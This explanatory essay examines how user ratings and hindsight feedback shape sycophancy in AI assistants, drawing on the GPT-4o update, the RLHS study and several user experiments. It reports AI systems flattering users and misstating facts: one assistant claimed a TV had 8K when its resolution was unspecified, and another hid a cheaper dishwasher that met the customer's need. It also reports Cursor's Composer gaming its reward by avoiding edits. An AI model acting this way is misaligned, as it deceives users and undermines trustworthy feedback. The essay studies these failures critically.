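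The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of user feedback contributing to sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second account, OpenAI reports that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed the assistant's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift.

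This is evidence that ratings can push an assistant towards sycophancy when they get too much weight, but it is little evidence about ratings of whole conversations, because users gave those thumbs ratings to single responses. OpenAI also hasn't published a comparison that leaves out only the thumbs ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much those ratings contributed.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they used it. The results were good. Some expert testers thought the assistant's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. If thumbs ratings had helped make the assistant sycophantic, a check that relied partly on them was unlikely to reveal it.

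### When the preference is weak

Developers rarely train on raw ratings alone, and a reward model built from other data may not share their faults. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to distort a user's beliefs or take over the user's decisions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. They then checked whether the share of harmful replies changed when they selected the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets.

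Selecting replies with the preference model did not substantially raise or lower the share of harmful ones, even though users had given conversations containing such replies more thumbs up than average. This suggests that the model had not simply copied users' apparent taste, but had not learned to counteract it either. It sometimes scored a harmful reply above a harmless alternative.

A flat average could also result from opposite effects on different prompts cancelling out, like those that Shapira and colleagues found when they separated prompts by the direction of the reward. Sharma and colleagues also warn that the model grading the replies sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference. As with the thumbs ratings, not all of the harm counted here is sycophancy. The test is still the most direct evidence that preference training does not always make an assistant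 worse.

Human preferences for agreement also look fairly weak in the data developers commonly use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies in three public datasets. The preferred reply was the more validating one more often than the rejected reply was, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right.

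The averages combine datasets with very different results. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap in favour of validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the replies they like. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. This fits the conjecture that people judge answers to their own questions more leniently, though the datasets differ in many other ways. A developer may therefore be able to reduce the problem by changing who rates and what they rate.

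Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't guarantee an improvement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic replies, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that either emphasized or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained with instructions emphasizing the values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. This effect was modest, even though the researchers had chosen the values to produce it.

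### Testing the peak-end rule in training

No public experiment so far isolates what peak-end weighting does in training, so the idea that assistants would learn to save their flattery for the end is still a prediction from the arithmetic. Meta's hearts and OpenAI's thumbs rated single replies, the simulated users in the study by Williams and colleagues had very short conversations, and Early and colleagues didn't train on people's ratings at all.

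Researchers could test this fairly cheaply with simulated users. They would generate several thousand ten-turn conversations about decisions like the man's, give every reply a pleasure score, and fit one reward model to the average of those scores and another to the peak-end rating. They would then train one copy of an assistant on each reward model and compare the candour of the two copies' replies turn by turn. The two sets of ratings should have the same spread before training. Otherwise the peak-end copy would receive larger rewards, and any difference in candour might only reflect stronger training.

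If the arithmetic is right, the copy trained on averages should become less candid from the first turn, while the copy trained on peak-end ratings should stay candid for longer before it changes too. The researchers should also start some test conversations in the middle, after eight turns of misplaced encouragement, and count how often each copy corrects the mistake. Simulated users can follow either rating rule exactly, so inconsistent ratings won't blur the comparison. A second round would need ratings from people to show which rule real users follow.

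## Ratings given after the consequences are known

One remedy for misleading end-of-chat ratings is to ask later, but the user may or may not know the consequences by then. Suppose the man with the bike shop signs his lease. If a survey reaches him a month later, before the shop has opened, he gives another retrospective rating of the same conversation, which he now remembers less well. If it reaches him after a year of trading, he gives a hindsight rating, because he now knows how many bikes he rents out each week.

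Delaying the rating does little to help by itself. It may weaken the peak-end rule, but the drifting conversation (B) also has a higher average pleasure than the steady one (A). The man needs the rental figures to see that the advice was bad.

When patients rate their care some time after a visit, their ratings can reflect the results more and the visit itself less. *Predictors of patient satisfaction* (Jackson, Chamberlin and Kroenke, 2001) followed 500 adults who had gone to a walk-in clinic with a physical symptom. Right after the visit, 52% rated their care as excellent, rising to 59% after two weeks and 63% after three months. The first ratings were higher if the doctor had explained what caused the symptom and how long it would probably last. The later ratings depended more on whether the symptom had improved and whether the patient needed another visit. The researchers also dropped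 their questions about the doctor's competence and compassion from the later surveys, because they doubted that patients would remember.

Follow-up ratings can be hard to interpret when time has passed and people have also learned something new. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who had just set goals with an AI chatbot gave it a recommendation score of 6.83, compared with 4.73 in a control group. The difference was 0.86 standard deviations at first but only 0.32 two weeks later. People may have forgotten what they liked about the chatbot, or they may have found that it helped less than they expected.

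### How a forecast gets into a rating

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that users who rate advice at the end of a conversation have to predict how useful it will be, because its value depends on what happens when they act on it. The assistant influences that prediction throughout the conversation, so training on these ratings rewards it for making users too optimistic.

The paper distinguishes two ways to value a conversation. In simplified form:

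foresight value = Σ (probability the user now gives each outcome) × (value of that outcome to the user)

hindsight value = Σ (probability of each outcome according to a separate model of the world) × (value of that outcome to the user)

Suppose a successful shop is worth +10 to the man, a failed one is worth −10, and not signing is worth 0. On the evidence, the shop has a 20% chance of succeeding, but by the end of B he believes the chance is 80%. The foresight value of signing is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6, and the hindsight value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. In A he doesn't sign, so both values are 0. A rating based on his forecast therefore puts B six points above A, but a rating based on the shop's real prospects puts B six points below A.

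Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. The evaluator compares two conversations after seeing N steps of what followed each one. If R₁ and R₂ are the full long-term values, the probability of preferring the first conversation is:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(R₁ − R₂ + error))

Here β measures how consistently the evaluator chooses the better option. The error can be positive or negative, but its size is at most:

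γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

The number γ, which is below 1, measures how much the user cares about each step compared with the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range over one point, the maximum error is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. With enough hindsight, the evaluator's choices come arbitrarily close to those of someone who saw the whole future. But a short look ahead guarantees very little for a user who cares nearly as much about the distant future as the near future. If γ is 0.99, the maximum error after fifty steps is still about 60.

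The proof assumes that the evaluator values a future by adding up its discounted rewards, and that any inconsistency in the evaluator's choices follows the formula. Real people may not meet these assumptions. For example, someone who judges a year in business by its best month and its last isn't adding up rewards, so the peak-end rule would affect hindsight ratings too. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator sees the real consequences, so simulated ones need a separate argument.

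### Training on simulated consequences

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer them to collect training data is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences instead. Their main example is an online shop with an AI assistant that knows every product's features. In one case, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. Option A ($1,860) and option C ($1,438) have 8K, but the resolution of option B ($1,010) isn't specified.

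An assistant trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K, and the customer chose B. An assistant trained with hindsight correctly recommended C.

The training data came from simulations in which a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played a customer who talked to the assistants of two shops and decided what to buy. For immediate feedback, the model chose the shop with the better service straight after the conversations. For hindsight feedback, it was first told how each purchase had turned out. In most of the tests, the researchers used "partial hindsight", where the model was given only limited information, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. They collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation in each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

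They scored each shopping decision separately for its true utility. A purchase that failed to meet the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so C would score 1 and A would score 0.77.

A small Llama 2 model trained on immediate feedback received nearly perfect satisfaction ratings (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1), but its average utility was −0.71, so its customers would have done better to leave without buying anything. The same model trained with partial hindsight did much better, at +0.18, but still fell far short of the 1 that a perfect adviser would score. A second training method, which learns directly from preferences without a reward model, produced similar results (−0.51 with immediate feedback and +0.18 with partial hindsight).

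The evidence on sycophancy is weaker. Liang and colleagues took a Llama 3 model trained only on shopping and tested how much its answers shifted when a user's preferences changed. Lower scores are better, and the model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training with hindsight. The differences go in the expected direction but are small. The shopping conversations were also too short to test for sycophantic drift.

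### If the simulated future is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do little harm as long as they don't depend on what the assistant told the user. The assistant then gains nothing by making the user overconfident, because the user's confidence no longer determines the outcome the evaluator sees. To test this, the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, and utility fell only from +0.18 to +0.12.

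But independent errors can still reward bad advice. If a simulator gives the bike shop a 40% chance instead of 20%, signing is worth −2, and "don't sign" remains the better advice. If it gives the shop a 60% chance, signing is worth +2. An assistant trained on that simulator would learn to recommend signing, even though it had no reason to manipulate anyone. If a simulator overestimates the chances of small businesses in general, every assistant trained on it would learn the same mistake.

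The simulator can also easily lose this independence if it reads the whole bike-shop conversation before predicting the shop's first year, because nine turns of encouragement may raise its forecast too. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. The simulator would still need facts from the conversation, such as the fifteen rentals a week, so someone would have to separate them from the encouragement.

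The good result with a weak simulator may not extend to harder forecasts. Whether a television has 8K is a simple fact, but a shop's future depends on rivals, the weather and how hard the owner works. The results also depend on the simulated customer's judgments, which were checked on ten scenarios. The model preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten, but a sample that small is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%.

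### People who learned the outcome minutes later

Liang and colleagues also tested two Llama 3 assistants with 200 people, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. Each person received a requirement for one product, questioned one of the assistants, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Afterward, buyers could keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

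| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings did not distinguish between the two assistants. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, they also did not correlate significantly with true utility, so customers who gave higher ratings were not detectably more likely to have bought the right thing.

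People gave the second rating within minutes of the first, which makes this a better test of hindsight than most follow-up surveys. They had no time to forget the conversation, so the drop of more than a point came from learning that their new television lacked the one feature they needed. The first ratings gave no sign of this problem, which is a more useful finding than the unsurprising drop.

The purchases were imaginary, the researchers had written the requirements, and the assistants' replies were generated in advance. The buyers also learned one fact that settled whether the advice was good, which few people who ask for advice about a career or a marriage ever do.

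### Three weeks of personal advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes a three-week experiment closer to that kind of advice. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. Participants with an assistant had twelve conversations of 7 to 20 turns, choosing from 16 topics about something possibly unwise that a person had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

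After each session, people with the sycophantic assistant found the conversation more helpful, felt more understood and were in a better mood than people with either of the other two assistants. Of these measures, only feeling understood increased over the three weeks. It rose faster with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one, even though neither remembered earlier sessions. A developer choosing among the three by session ratings would have picked the sycophantic one, and collecting ratings for longer would have given the developer more reason to pick it.

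Other survey results were less favourable to the sycophantic assistant. People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. People with the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, compared with only 0.13 points for those with the sycophantic one. People with the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their real social contact, although they spent about as much time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that they were less satisfied because the AI had come so close to matching the people in their lives, but the experiment didn't manipulate that comparison directly.

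These effects are small, around a fifth of a standard deviation for both the preference and social satisfaction. The sycophantic assistant had no detectable effect on people's intellectual humility, emotional well-being or sense of being understood by others. Turning to an AI more readily isn't always harmful, since some people have nobody sensible to ask. Because the no-AI group answered only the first and last surveys, the weekly results can't show whether people would have been happier without an assistant.

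A hindsight rating would probably have missed the change as well, because hardly anyone would notice that their satisfaction with their friends was 0.19 points lower than it might have been, let alone blame a chatbot for it. The researchers detected the difference by comparing randomly assigned groups. Asking people to rate old conversations again won't be enough to find effects like this, so a developer worried about them needs an experiment that measures people's lives.

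Comparison groups matter for apparent benefits too. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those people said they had followed its advice. When asked how the advice had affected how they felt, those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't.

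People in a control group who had only discussed their hobbies showed the same difference, so what looks like a good hindsight rating may not reflect the quality of the advice. The personal advice had no more lasting benefit for well-being than the hobby chat. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who follow advice may already be more motivated to change, or may report improvement because they think the study expects it. In the first session, discussing a personal problem left people feeling slightly worse than discussing a hobby, but this difference was gone by the follow-up. Immediate feelings can therefore make a conversation look worse than it was, as well as better.

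### Where hindsight has little to show

When good advice prevents a mistake, the user often never sees what it prevented. If the man follows the steady assistant's advice and doesn't sign, he never learns that the shop would have failed, and he may believe for years that a cautious machine talked him out of his dream. Likewise, people in the shopping study who bought nothing had learned nothing more by the time they gave their second rating. Ratings given in hindsight therefore penalize bad encouragement more reliably than they reward good warnings. Simulation can help here by showing the man how the year would probably have gone if he had signed. It can't help much when an assistant comforts someone after a death, because comfort was the purpose of the conversation and no later event will show whether it was good.

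The user's rating may also fail to reflect harm to other people. The formulas above measure value to the user, so harm to someone else counts only to the extent that the user cares about it. Someone whose assistant says they don't owe their sister an apology may be content a month later, even if their sister is still upset. This worry is realistic because the three-week experiment found that the sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other two assistants' advice. To detect such harm, a developer would have to ask the sister, which raises privacy problems, or have a separate judge consider her interests.

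Some users never discover that they were misled. In the Claude data, approval stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and fell only in cases where they typically voiced regret. Training with partial hindsight can even reward a new kind of deception. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks. Because partial hindsight covers only the product bought, the evaluator could not see that the customer had overpaid by $180.

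Even a user who sees the outcome may draw the wrong lesson from it, because the outcome may be due to luck. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) lists outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, among four well-evidenced biases. If the shop has a 20% chance of succeeding, one in five men told to sign will do well and may give the assistant five stars. Patients may likewise credit a doctor for a recovery that would have happened anyway. Jackson and colleagues excluded patients who came mainly for colds and similar infections, because 90% of these infections clear up within two weeks.

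Averaging over many users mostly solves this. If success earns five stars and failure one, advice to sign such leases averages 1.8 stars, and the developer can see that it is bad. Averages work less well when the harm is rare and severe, because one star is the lowest score a user can give, whether they lost an afternoon or a house. Advice that delights 99 users and ruins the hundredth averages 4.96 stars, well above cautious advice that everyone rates at four. Luck can also affect many users at once, as when a rising market makes a year's reckless investment advice look wise.

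### Drop-out, delay and blame

Many users never answer a follow-up survey. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 (37%) took part. Paid volunteers are much easier to keep over short periods. About 95% of participants returned for Luettgau and colleagues' follow-up, and 84% of those with an assistant in the three-week experiment completed all twelve sessions.

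Missing answers matter most when they depend on the outcome. Suppose 1,000 people sign a lease like the man's, and 200 of them succeed. If 60% of those who succeed answer the survey, all giving five stars, and 20% of the others answer, all giving one, the average is 2.7 stars. If everyone answered in the same way, it would be 1.8. *Living with AI Companions* uses a statistical correction for differences in how likely people were to return, but any such correction depends on assumptions about those who didn't.

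Long delays also make a rating less useful for training. A hindsight rating of advice about a lease may not be available for a year, and by then the developer has probably replaced the assistant that gave the advice. Simulating the outcomes avoids the wait, although creating the full set of comparisons took Liang and colleagues more than two days of computing.

A hindsight rating also doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, since one star for a failed shop doesn't show which reply was at fault. The failure may have had nothing to do with the conversation. A developer could use hindsight ratings to find conversations with bad outcomes, then score each reply for candour to find where they went wrong. Candour scores would also help the developer find bad advice that happened to turn out well.

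### What developers have reported

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when it collected and used feedback. A few months later, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) added that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. In neither statement did OpenAI explain how it measures long-term satisfaction, how much weight it gives that measure in training, or whether doing so has reduced sycophancy. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the company collects hindsight ratings at all.

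In the second statement, OpenAI names one long-term measure, whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats it as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to a sycophantic assistant than to a disapproving one, so counting returns could reward the behaviour that the company wants to reduce. Users may also return before they have learned how the earlier advice turned out.

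Han and colleagues at Meta trained on heart reactions partly because hearts were linked to users staying. They compared heart and thumbs reactions from a user's first day with whether that user was still active 8 to 14 days later. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up. They did not train on retention itself, and they warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to model. Users who gave more hearts may have stayed because they liked the assistant to begin with.

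The clearest public example of training on later events comes from programming, where results appear quickly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses to its work. Feedback usually arrives within an hour, and the company can release an updated model every five hours. In a test with users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit's survival is some evidence that it worked, and stronger evidence than a thumbs up.

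Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. An assistant trained on the consequences of its advice could similarly learn to withhold advice. It could tell the man only that the decision was his, and so avoid a penalty if the shop failed.
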